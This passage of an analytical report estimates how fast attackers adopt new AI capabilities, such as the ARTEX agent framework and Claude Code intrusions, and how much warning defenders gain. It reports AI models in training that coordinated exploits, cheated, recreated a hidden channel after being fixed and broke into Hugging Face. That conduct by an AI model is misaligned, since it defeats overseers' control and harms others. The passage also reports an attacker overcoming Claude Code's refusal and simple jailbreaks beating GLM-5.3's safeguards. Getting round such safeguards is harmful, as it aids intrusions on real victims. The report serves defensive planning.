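A fairer test is to count the capabilities that attackers used within a fixed period after release, such as two months. By that measure, the table shows no clear trend. The 2026 ARTEX case falls within two months, but in 2022 a criminal posted code written with ChatGPT's help only three weeks after its release. The Chinese group Salmon Typhoon may also have started using ChatGPT within two months.

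Attackers probably make new AI tools routine faster than they used to, but it is unclear whether they also try them sooner. Criminal coding with AI became routine about three years after ChatGPT's release. AI-run intrusions became routine about 21 months after the preview of Claude Code, but only about three months after the release of ARTEX. Better detection is unlikely to explain ARTEX's lead over older frameworks, because Intezer counted several of them with the same method and found ARTEX far ahead. But these are only three products, and each built on the one before. People who installed ARTEX in October 2026 had had almost four years to get used to working with language models.

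### Old methods that still pay

An attacker with a working method has little reason to replace it. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) models this idea mathematically and tests it on records of real attacks. The model covers mass attackers, who target large numbers of ordinary computers, but not groups that choose a few valuable ones.

In the model, an attacker already has an exploit that earns money from every computer it still works on. That number shrinks as owners install fixes. The attacker can develop an exploit for another flaw, but has to pay for the work up front. The best time to switch is

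*T* = (1/δ) × ln[*C*/*r* − *N* × δ/(λ + δ)]

Here *C* is the cost of the new exploit, *r* is the revenue from one computer, and *N* is the number of extra computers that the new exploit would reach. λ is the rate at which owners install fixes, and δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. The attacker waits longer if the new exploit is expensive, and switches sooner if it reaches many more computers or earns more from each.

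The wait can be sensitive to the exploit's cost, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose δ is 0.2 per year, λ is 0.8 per year, and the exploit costs 12 times the revenue from one computer and reaches 50 extra computers. The bracket is then 12 − 10 = 2, and the attacker waits about three and a half years. If the cost falls by about 8%, to 11 times that revenue, the bracket is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the attacker switches at once. This could help explain why attackers may ignore a capability for years and then take it up suddenly.

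Allodi and colleagues tested the model on data that the security company Symantec had collected from more than a million computers. They analysed about 2.3 million records, each pairing an attack with a later one on a similar computer, and checked whether both used the same flaw. The later attack was more likely to use the old flaw than a new one until the gap between attacks reached around 800 days. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. An earlier version, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), put the typical life of an exploit at two years.

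Mass attackers also tended to use only one exploit for each version of a program. The main exception involved two flaws in Internet Explorer 7. The exploit code for one was essentially a rearranged copy of the code for the other, so adding it took almost no extra work, which fits the theory well.

These findings are compatible with cases like React2Shell, which two Chinese groups attacked within a day of its disclosure. A few attackers can rush to use a new flaw while most carry on with what they have.

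The statistical support is weaker than the size of the data suggests. The full regression explained about 13% of the variation in how many computers were attacked. Without details about the victims, such as their country and how often attackers targeted them, it explained less than 2%. Allodi and colleagues also mention rival explanations: perhaps only a handful of people could write good exploits, or attackers struggled to find suppliers for the other parts of an attack. The data date from 2013 or earlier, so they don't cover attackers' use of AI.

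The same reasoning applies to AI if *C* includes learning a new tool, testing it and changing how a gang works. LameHug suggests that the gain can be small even for a skilled group. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* cites a judgement by the security company CrowdStrike that using a language model did not make the malware meaningfully more effective or sophisticated. If APT28 expected so small a gain, it had no reason to hurry.

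### What a criminal business has to get past

A capability can be useful to one attacker and still not spread. In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues treat cybercrime as a kind of entrepreneurship and ask what lets a new crime start, grow and eventually level off. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* sets out their account as six stages. The table's right-hand column applies these stages to fraud with cloned voices.

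| Stage | What it means | Cloned voices |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Something makes the crime possible | Cloning software was available online by 2019 |
| Barriers to entry | Beginners need certain skills or resources | Cloning a voice took effort and a lot of audio |
| Pathways to scale | Somebody finds a way to do it in bulk | From 2023, a cheap product needed about a minute of speech |
| Bottlenecks | Some other part of the crime limits growth | Thieves need bank accounts and people to move the money |
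| Weak defenders | Nobody effectively stops the crime | Four of six cloning products tested in 2025 had no technical check of the speaker's consent |
| Saturation | Criminals compete for the same victims or resources | Victims may learn to hang up and call back |

The 2019 theft needed only the first two stages, because taking €220,000 from one victim justified the effort. Routine use also needs the remaining stages, which helps explain why isolated cases can come years before a crime becomes common.

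Criminals also have trouble paying for experiments. In a summary on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers point out that a malware gang can't raise venture capital or sell shares, so it has to fund new ideas out of its profits. They call this "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". Unlike legitimate start-ups, most gangs can't lose money on AI for two years while they work out how to use it.

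AI often fails to help with the bottleneck. According to *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, coding is a fairly marginal skill in most cybercrime, because criminals reuse ready-made scripts. They spend more effort finding customers, running servers and turning stolen goods into cash. The researchers expected to see a market for AI agents that do this routine work, but found almost no discussion of one up to the end of 2025.

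Some markets also show signs of saturation. Some romance scammers complained that lonely people now talk to AI companions instead of to them. People who run spam websites said that Google's AI summaries had taken their visitors, and they responded by using AI to produce even more pages. AI spread quickly in that business while each page was earning less, so fast uptake doesn't always mean that attackers are gaining much.

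### Tools that replace skill

Most criminals never learn the hardest parts of their trade, because they can buy those parts as a product. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* describes how this developed before AI. People first sold attack tools that were hard to use, so others made money by helping buyers set them up. Eventually sellers combined the tool and the help into a service, and customers no longer needed to understand the tool or its setup.

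In *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026), Christopher Koch argued that the same would happen with AI, and that small criminals would use services with the difficult work built in rather than all becoming advanced hackers. Koch expected criminal services that package whole AI-run workflows, and let more attackers run multi-step campaigns, to appear in 18 to 36 months. ARTEX did something very similar for free before the end of that year. Koch was right about how the capability would spread but much too cautious about the timing.

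A convenient product spreads quickly only if the technology inside it works. WormGPT was easy to buy but was little more than a chatbot without safeguards, and even when criminals did use it, the results could be poor. CSIS reports that two kinds of ransomware, FunkLocker and RALord, had the same encryption flaws, which came from templates that WormGPT had generated.

CrowdStrike, as quoted by CSIS, assesses that moderately resourced groups will probably gain the most from AI. Its examples include Akira, a ransomware group that has hit more than 250 organisations. Such groups know enough to notice when a model makes a mistake, but they lacked the staff to work as fast as an elite team. Beginners often can't spot the mistakes, and elite teams could already do most of the work without AI. If this is right, the middle group should adopt a raw model first, and beginners should follow once somebody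 turns it into a tool like ARTEX.

### Falling prices

A capability that costs too much for small thefts today may soon be affordable. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) had earlier estimated a 5- to 10-fold fall a year.

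These rates give a rough idea of how long price alone could hold an attacker back. In October 2026, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, described a test in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built attacks on recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of computing each. It worked from fixes that Firefox's maker had published but not yet delivered to users. A ransomware gang can easily afford $1,000. A thief who can spend only $10 has to wait for the price to fall 100-fold, which would take

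ln(100)/ln(13) ≈ 1.8 years

at Epoch AI's rate, or about 2.9 years if prices fall 5-fold a year. The actual wait could be shorter if one $1,000 exploit works on many victims, or if somebody gives it away.

Prices for hacking tasks also differ widely between models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared prices on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, or about 45 times less.

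That comparison covers only tasks that were easy for both models. The institute also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and wasn't among the leading models even then. So low prices have mainly helped attackers with simple work, which is enough against badly protected targets.

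The time it took and the risk of relying on code that did not work were probably bigger obstacles for criminals than the price of AI. A ChatGPT account was free from the first day, but coding with AI took about three years to become routine among criminals.

### Safeguards, bans and stolen accounts

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* concludes that developers' safeguards slow criminals down, even though many individuals get around them. A bypass that stops working after a week is a nuisance for one person, but it is very hard to build a business that depends on one.

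The same researchers suggest using black-market prices to measure the effect of safeguards. In 2023, someone on a forum charged $1 each for fake nude images of real women. Nobody would have paid if a free chatbot had produced such images on request. A rising price would suggest that safeguards were working, and a falling price the opposite.

Safeguards may deter beginners permanently but delay skilled attackers by less than an hour. Between 2025 and 2026, one person used Claude Code and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Claude Code at first refused to scout the targets, but CSIS reports that the attacker overcame the refusal and was attacking live systems within 40 minutes.

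A ban also stops an attacker only until they get another account. Forum threads about reselling OpenAI credit became more common within a few months of ChatGPT's release. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* describes a busy trade in accounts on all the main chatbots, with services to help banned users return. Some buyers just wanted a cheap premium account because they kept reaching their usage limits.

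Some of what is sold in this trade is stolen. Advertisements for stolen ChatGPT accounts were already common on two forums that Sophos examined in 2023. Amazon says that by the autumn of 2026, China-linked groups were using ARTEX itself to steal paid access to AI models on a large scale. Stolen access lets an attacker use a strong model at someone else's expense. The activity also appears in the AI company's logs under a legitimate customer's name, which could delay both the ban and the public report.

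The trade is unreliable, however. Since January 2026, people pretending to sell access to Claude have increasingly cheated forum members. The forum posts also don't show how many serious attackers depend on stolen accounts, or how long a typical ban keeps them out. Bans may delay attackers by only a few hours, or they may drive many to weaker models for months.

### The open-weight gap

Attackers don't need an account if they can download a good enough model. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, bases this on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which scored about as well as the best closed models had that much earlier.

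The UK institute's July estimate of four to seven months was for an older model, GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, but on the simulated networks it matched only one released almost seven months before it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found a gap of about four months, with GLM-5.2 similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6. Epoch AI used a different model and measure, so its estimate and the UK institute's don't show that the gap widened between July and October.

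AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its result whether open-weight models would soon repeat the leap that Mythos had made in April. In September, Anthropic concluded that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had done so. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model, like Mythos, was good at building complete exploits on its own. Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

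On Epoch AI's measure, GLM-5.3 matched closed models from around January or February 2026, before Mythos was announced, so it may not have been as good as Mythos. Anthropic also competes with Zhipu, so it has an interest in presenting GLM-5.3 as dangerous. But the two findings are compatible, because a model can do the same kind of work as Mythos but less reliably.

In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Safeguards matter less on open-weight models anyway, because someone with the weights can usually remove them.

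The gap between the leading models and open-weight ones limits how long a developer can keep a capability from attackers by restricting access to it. The gap matters little for capabilities already on general sale. The criminals and spies who ran intrusions with Claude Code in 2025, for example, didn't wait for an open-weight equivalent. The gap is also longer for people with ordinary computers, because the best open-weight models need expensive hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the leading models from a year or less earlier. That estimate covers general AI performance rather than hacking.

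### Which causes fit the cases

The next table compares five of the cases on four possible causes. The entries are rough judgements based on the evidence above.

| Case | Cheap to use? | Safeguards in the way? | Easy for beginners? | Gain over older methods | Delay to earliest known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face swapping, 2018 | Yes | No | No | Small at first | Over 4 years |
| ChatGPT for criminal coding, 2022 | Yes | Some | Partly | Small | 3 weeks, but about 3 years to routine use |
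| LameHug's model, 2024 | Yes | Few | No | Very small | 8 months at most |
| Claude Code, 2025 | Fairly | Yes | No | Large | 5 months at most |
| ARTEX, 2026 | Yes | Few | Mostly | Large | Under 2 months, and about 3 to routine use |

Face swapping is the most useful case for ruling out explanations. Anyone could download the software for free, and no company could ban its users. If the date of the Hong Kong loan fraud is roughly right, lack of access, high prices and safeguards cannot explain a delay of over four years. That leaves poor quality, lack of skill, difficulty collecting the money, and older tricks that still worked.

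By contrast, attackers were using Claude Code to run intrusions within five months, even though it had safeguards, needed a skilled user and came from a company that watched for abuse. The gain seems to have been large enough to outweigh all three obstacles.

So the size of the gain fits the delays better than price or safeguards do. But this reasoning can be circular, because it is easy to call a gain large after attackers have rushed to get it. The work-averse model has the same weakness when applied to AI, because it can fit any delay if one assumes the right amount of effort and money. Nobody has measured how much of either a gang needs to adopt an AI tool. A proper test would estimate the gain when a capability is released, then measure how fast attackers take it up.

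Demand alone does not guarantee fast uptake either. Attackers had long wanted unknown software flaws. The first known criminal attempt came about three months after Claude Opus 4.6 went on sale, so most of the 18 months between Google's demonstration and that attempt was probably access delay. In this case, restricting access could have delayed attackers significantly, at least until comparable models appeared.

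The best evidence that packaging affects uptake is that ARTEX spread far more widely than older free frameworks that could use the same models at the same prices and with the same safeguards. Publicity could explain part of that lead, though ARTEX was already spreading quickly before its developer withdrew it in October.

In other cases, several causes changed at once. When ElevenLabs launched in 2023, voice cloning became cheaper, easier and possible with much less audio on the same day. Nobody can tell from the later frauds which change mattered most. The FBI attributes the popularity of DeepSeek models in attackers' ARTEX consoles to the models' low cost and lack of visible safeguards, and again nobody can tell which mattered more. If DeepSeek tightened its safeguards and kept its prices the same, investigators could see whether attackers moved to another model.

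Lack of skill is hard to distinguish from lack of need. A fraudster who tries a chatbot, gets a bad answer and goes back to an old script looks the same in the records as one who never saw a reason to try. The forum researchers put more weight on missing skills and resources, while MalwareTech thinks the existing methods are easier. Better tools would quickly bring in attackers who lack skill, but those content with their present methods may not change until those methods stop working.

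## How much usable warning does the delay add?

In the known cases, attackers took from under two months to more than four years to start using a new capability. The delay helps defenders only if they use it to prepare, so the amount of usable warning depends on both when defenders start preparing and when attackers start using the capability.

### The calculation

Warning time is the sum of two intervals minus a third:

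warning time = (evaluation to release) + (release to harmful use) − (evaluation to the start of defensive work)

The first two intervals add up to the whole period from the evaluation to the harm. The release date therefore cancels out, and the usable warning is the time between the start of defensive work and the harm. A later release still helps if it postpones the harm. But if a developer holds a model back for three months and defenders also start three months later, the defenders gain no extra time.

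The developer of the invented model that finds flaws in office software tested it on 1 January and put it on sale on 1 April. The public first heard of an attack on 22 October.

| When defenders start work | Warning before the skilled group's attack (22 April, year 1) | Warning before the gang's attack (1 April, year 2) | Warning before routine use (1 July, year 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February, a month after the evaluation | 80 days | 14 months | 29 months |
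| 1 April, when the model goes on sale | 3 weeks | 12 months | 27 months |
| 22 October, when the public hears of the attack | Minus 6 months | About 5 months | About 20 months |

Warning time is usable only if it is longer than the defensive work takes. Suppose a company needs six months to replace an outdated login system. Whether it starts in February, April or October, it can't finish before the skilled group attacks. It can finish well before the gang attacks if it starts in February or April, but it will be three weeks late if it starts in October.

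Some tools have no first interval. One engineer published ARTEX, the free program that runs intrusions with AI agents, and there is no public record of anyone testing it for danger beforehand. For such a tool, the warning starts at release at the earliest, unless defenders treat a test of something similar as the warning.

### Waiting for proof

Many organisations would like to see a real attack before they spend money. They then start work on the date of the first attack plus the reporting delay, so their warning before that attack is

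(date of first attack) − (date of first attack + reporting delay) = −(reporting delay)

The uptake delay does not affect the result. If the skilled group had taken three years to attack instead of three weeks, a company that waited for the public report would still have started six months too late. Later victims get some warning, equal to the time between the first attack and the attack on them, minus the reporting delay.

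Fast reporting therefore helps later victims but not the first ones. A hacker broke into several South Korean financial institutions between late September and early October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) came out on 7 October, at most two or three weeks after the first breach. The attackers took the personal information of roughly 67,000 people, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). CrowdStrike's report came too late for them, but a bank in another country could still have used it.

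Official alerts took longer. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, warned on 5 December of a broader shift to largely automated attacks. It dated the start of these campaigns to October at the latest, so it came at least five weeks after they began.

A warning that names a tool can also go out of date quickly. The security firm ReversingLabs examined 184 builds from 11 modified versions of ARTEX and found AI agents replacing blocked internet addresses within minutes, as The Hacker News reported. A company that waits for a list of addresses to block will receive one that is already partly useless. The agents' behaviour changes much less between versions, and defenders can prepare for it without knowing which tool will become popular.

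People can also notice a warning sign but stop responding to it too early. Weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, this activity caused an outage, after which OpenAI discovered it, fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the agents had recreated their communication channel, which they later used in the break-in.

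### Delays that cannot be added together

The delay before open-weight models catch up and the delay while attackers learn to use them add up only for attackers who have to wait for the open weights. Open-weight models match closed ones on cyber tasks after four to seven months, and these attackers might need another five months to learn to use them, for a total of nine to twelve months.

The attackers who used Claude Code in 2025 did not have to wait for open-weight models to catch up, so adding the open-weight gap to their uptake delay would overstate their victims' warning by four to seven months. The suspect in the South Korean case also used Claude Code alongside ARTEX, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026).

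AISI calls the open-weight gap "a preparation time" for defenders, meaning the period before today's most advanced capabilities might become available without the same safeguards. But an attacker who can get past the safeguards on a commercial model doesn't have to wait for that period to end.

Even attackers who have to wait for a model may need less time than the sum of the two delays, because they can learn while they wait. Suppose open weights arrive six months after a closed model goes on sale, and a gang needs five months of practice. If the gang starts practising when the weights come out, it can attack after eleven months, but if it has already practised on a weaker model, it can attack after six, the longer of the two delays. Agent frameworks make this overlap more likely, because their users can connect a new model to a tool they already know.

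Access delay does sometimes matter. When Anthropic restricted Mythos, almost no attacker could simply open an account, so most faced a real delay that defenders could count as warning time.

### The first attacker and the typical one

An average delay can be a very poor guide to when the first attack will come. Suppose 50 groups want to use a new capability, act independently, and each take 24 months on average. Suppose also that their delays are exponentially distributed, which means that a group that hasn't started yet has the same chance of starting in the next month no matter how long it has already waited.

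The chance that one group still hasn't started after *t* months is e^(−*t*/24). The chance that none of the 50 has started is that number multiplied by itself 50 times, or e^(−50*t*/24). The first group therefore starts, on average, after

24/50 = 0.48 months

or about 15 days. There is an 88% chance that at least one group starts within the first month. The slowest group takes nine years on average. A report that attackers need two years to adopt a capability would be accurate in this example, and the first victim would have had two weeks.

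The exponential distribution makes the result extreme because it allows a group to attack on the first day. Real attackers need time to get access, learn the tool and choose a target. The next table adds a minimum preparation time and keeps the average delay at 24 months.

| Minimum preparation time | First of 50 groups starts, on average | First of 500 groups starts, on average | Half of the groups are likely to have started by |
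|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 days | 1.5 days | 17 months |
| 3 months | 3.4 months | 3.0 months | 18 months |
| 6 months | 6.4 months | 6.0 months | 18 months |

With a three-month minimum, the average wait for the first group is 3 + 21/50 = 3.42 months, about seven times as long as before. The number of groups, which nobody knows, then hardly matters. For protecting the first victim, an estimate of the minimum time an attacker needs is therefore more useful than an estimate of the average. That minimum is probably falling as tools do more of the preparation.

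The groups may also not be independent. If all 50 rely on five toolmakers who each take 24 months on average, the first attack comes after 24/5 = 4.8 months. Shared suppliers delay the first attack, but then many groups can start at once. This resembles what happened in autumn 2026, when many attackers seem to have started only after somebody published a convenient tool.

Whether the first attacker or the typical one matters more depends on the kind of harm. Fraud does more damage as more people commit it. Suppose each active group does the same amount of harm every month, and defenders need six months to finish their work. If all 50 groups had started on the first day, they would have had 300 group-months of attacks before the defences were ready. With exponential delays and no minimum, the expected number is

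50 × [6 − 24 × (1 − e^(−6/24))] ≈ 35

so the delay spares victims about 88% of the harm.

The same delay adds almost no usable warning if a single attack can be catastrophic, because the chance that none of the 50 groups attacks within the six months is e^(−12.5), or about 1 in 270,000. Toner accepts that one attack with future AI could kill thousands or even millions of people, and the average delay is the wrong figure to use when planning for such an attack.

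Not every group that could attack first would cause a catastrophe. If only two of the 50 are willing and able to cause one, the first of those two starts after 12 months on average. Many cyberattacks also fall between the two kinds of harm. For example, one attack on customers of ConnectWise's backup service gave the attackers a route into more than 2,250 other organisations' systems, according to the FBI. A single early attacker who picks the right supplier can do as much damage as hundreds of ordinary attackers.

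### From the spring tests to ARTEX

The events of 2026 allow a rough test of the method. The warning came from simulated attacks by Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to complete a second simulated attack, on an industrial site.

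A month later the results were stronger. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos completed the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company attack in 3 of 10. AISI wrote that there was "a critical window to build resilience".

Warning time runs until malicious use of ARTEX began, in August at the latest. For mass use, a reasonable starting date is 9 October, when at least 900 new exposed consoles a week began appearing. The table shows how much warning a defender would have had after acting on each sign.

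| Sign of danger | Date in 2026 | Warning before first known malicious use (August) | Warning before mass use (9 October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement of Mythos | 7 April | 4 to 5 months | 6 months |
| Second set of results from AISI | May | 2 to 4 months | 4 to 5 months |
| Google's report that some attackers were moving to AI agents | 8 September | 1 to 5 weeks late | 1 month |
| Report on the South Korean attacks by CrowdStrike | 7 October | 5 to 10 weeks late | 2 days |
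| Detailed advice from Google Threat Intelligence Group | 30 October | 9 to 13 weeks late | 3 weeks late |
| First ARTEX alert from the FBI | 13 November | 10 to 15 weeks late | 5 weeks late |

So a defender who took the spring tests seriously had about six months before mass use began. The FBI's warning came five weeks after it began. The console count includes researchers and legitimate testers, but other evidence also points to a surge in real attacks that autumn. McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, reported "explosive growth" in successful attacks by AI agents in November. Their employer, Wiz, sells cloud security, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

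However, the tests only loosely match the attacks, so the six months is not a measured delay for one capability. The ARTEX attackers mainly used cheap Chinese models that could not have repeated Mythos's results. In AISI's simulated company network, GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it had tested by July, matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse, but AISI estimated that a full-length run with it cost only $1.19, compared with about $85 for Opus. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, which is worthwhile if many targets are poorly defended.

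The tests also differed from real attacks. AISI's simulations began with the attacker inside the network, and had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos would be able to attack well-defended systems. ARTEX users first had to get in from outside, often through neglected websites such as supplier portals.

The choice of starting date is also somewhat arbitrary, because a careful reader could have seen the danger before Mythos. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that results kept improving as the models got more computing power, with no plateau. Real incidents had also begun by then. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* lists seven cases of AI systems attacking or escaping their limits between November 2025 and August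 2026.

The definition of harm changes the result even more. If harm means any intrusion run by a coding agent, the first known case was under way by July 2025, nine months before the announcement of Mythos. The warning from the spring tests would then be minus nine months, although the same tests can still be an early warning of a wave of attacks.

Defenders could still use the six months to fix common weaknesses, because doing so didn't require them to predict ARTEX. In April, AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep full logs. According to the FBI, the weaknesses that ARTEX users later exploited included weak administrator passwords and missing login checks. Organisations that followed the advice would have closed some of these gaps before ARTEX existed. Nobody knows how many followed it, because failed attacks on well-maintained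 systems rarely make the news.

### The case for counting the delay

The best reason to count the delay as extra warning is that most harm from AI misuse so far has grown with the number of attacks, and most attackers have been slow to use new capabilities. Even an unreliable delay protects many people from this kind of harm. A bank that changes how it confirms payments within a year will not stop the first cloned-voice fraud but may prevent hundreds of later ones.

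The delay also makes temporary restrictions more useful. Toner's adaptation buffer depends on defenders working while access is limited. If some attackers take another year to start using a capability after the restrictions end, defenders have more time to finish that work.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a broader case for preparing society. They are known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" whose economic effects will arrive slowly, because companies have to build products, change how people work and deal with regulation. They don't extend this argument to misuse because, in their view, an attacker can do harm without first getting a whole organisation to change how it works.

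Their argument about misuse depends instead on the balance between attack and defence. They point out that for years, automated tools that anyone could download have been finding software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders benefited because they had the same tools and better access to their own systems. Defences also improved after computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage on the early internet. Society responded with better browsers, automated testing, rewards for people who report flaws, and faster repairs, without restricting access to computers.

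Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful, with 15-year-olds taking major shopping websites offline, and they expect AI to cause similar trouble for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. But they think strict controls on AI models would gain only a few months, because open-weight models are so close behind. Like Toner, they expect longer-lasting controls to require increasingly intrusive powers, and they think a single technical breakthrough could defeat the controls. Resilience spreads the defence across many organisations, so it doesn't all fail at once.

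This case is strong partly because it doesn't depend on a long delay. Tested backups and fast repairs help against an attacker who strikes next week, and against one who doesn't use AI. If the delay turns out to be long, defenders finish more of the work.

Kapoor and Narayanan may concede too much on one point, because although a lone attacker with ARTEX can avoid the slow changes that a company has to make, many criminal businesses have had to make similar ones. Slow adoption therefore seems to have held back the typical criminal, though it gives little protection against the first to use a new capability.

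Getting people to act is the harder problem for Kapoor and Narayanan's case. Resilience needs money, new laws and cooperation between many agencies, and they say the US federal government is not known for being good at this. If governments take a year to start, a six-month warning runs out before any work begins. Kapoor and Narayanan also see a role for tests before release, which could give defenders more time if done well. Their position therefore allows for using short delays, but they reject a strategy that depends on extending those delays indefinitely.

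### Planning for a delay that nobody can predict

Someone might object that the delay is too unpredictable to count as usable warning. The longest known delay is more than twenty times the shortest, and nobody predicted that one free tool would set off the wave of autumn 2026.

The results of the tests that provide the warning are also hard to predict. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. Both models did so well on the longest tasks that AISI's tests could barely measure their ability. Until testers build harder tests, they may not notice the next jump straight away, which would delay the warning.

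The danger also keeps growing during the warning period. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it becomes about 2.4 times as long in six months (2^(6/4.7)). Defences designed for April's models would then have to withstand much better models in October.

These are good reasons not to plan around the average, and a defender can plan around a short delay instead. If one attacker's delay is exponentially distributed with an average of 24 months, there is a 10% chance that it will be shorter than about two and a half months. A defender who wants to be ready in nine cases out of ten should therefore start with the work that fits into ten or eleven weeks. For the first of 50 such attackers, the equivalent figure is a day and a half, so defenders would have to be ready when the model comes out.

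Preparing early wastes effort if the attack never comes. Most free agent frameworks have no known link to a real attack, so a company that prepared separately for each one would have done mostly unnecessary work. Preparing for what many of these tools have in common makes more sense.

### When a capability is especially useful

Another objection is that the delay may be shortest when defenders most need it. In the known cases, the length of the delay is more closely related to how much attackers gained than to prices or safeguards. If that holds generally, an average over many capabilities will include many long delays for capabilities that attackers barely wanted.

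Suppose nine capabilities of little value each take 24 months to come into use, and one very valuable capability takes a month. The average delay is almost 22 months. But if the valuable capability does as much harm as the other nine combined, half of the harm comes from a capability with a one-month delay, and the average weighted by harm is only 12.5 months. That average would be even lower if the valuable capability did a larger share of the harm.

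This objection is largely right about uptake delay, but it doesn't apply to access delay in the same way. For example, attackers badly wanted unknown software flaws, but probably had to wait for access to a model that could find them. If attackers will use a capability as soon as they get it, almost all the warning comes from the time before they get it. Restricting the release of such a capability is therefore worth more than restricting one that attackers would ignore for two years anyway.

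Capabilities that help attackers often help defenders too. Software makers began disclosing many more flaws two or three months after Mythos appeared. A well-staffed software company can therefore benefit from a capability with a very short uptake delay, but a small hospital probably can't, because it has to install the resulting fixes and may have nobody to do it.

### Terrorists

All the dated cases involve criminals, fraudsters, hackers who work for governments, or AI models acting during a test, and none involves a terrorist group. The habits that slow down profit-seekers may therefore be a poor guide to how the people most likely to want mass deaths would behave.

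Terrorists could be faster than criminals to use new AI capabilities. A ransomware gang has an income to protect and can often earn it without new technology. A terrorist group may have no method that works well enough, so it has less to lose by trying something new. It may accept a plan that will probably fail, and it may need to succeed only once. But terrorists may also have less money, fewer skilled people and fewer chances to practise without being caught. We can't tell which of these differences matters more by guessing at their motives.

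How much usable warning the delay adds also depends on the kind of attack. An intruder can carry out a whole cyberattack online, while a biological attack requires materials and laboratory work. CSIS describes two studies that show how much AI's effect can differ between written and laboratory tasks. In one, the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for people without expert training who used a leading model as for those who used only the internet. (If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have.) In the other, 153 people did real laboratory work, and AI had no significant effect on whether they completed several stages of it.

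The laboratory study used models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show what later models can do. In August 2026, researchers reported that AI had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. This took experts, specially adapted models and a lot of laboratory screening, so it is much better evidence of what a well-equipped laboratory can do than of what a lone novice can do.

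The safest reply to the objection is to assume no uptake delay for terrorists. The warning is then the time before the group can get the model plus the time the physical work takes. Both can be estimated without assuming anything about criminals' habits. CSIS recommends testing separately what novices, experts, organisations and states can achieve with and without a model, which would make these estimates more reliable.

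Defenders can also lengthen the physical part. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest better screening of synthetic DNA orders and tracking access to dangerous materials. Both would work whether or not a terrorist had used AI. Toner also proposes DNA screening, along with stockpiles of protective equipment and faster vaccine production. When she wrote, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens. The US government's updated framework for screening DNA orders was due in August 2025 but was still unfinished a year later.
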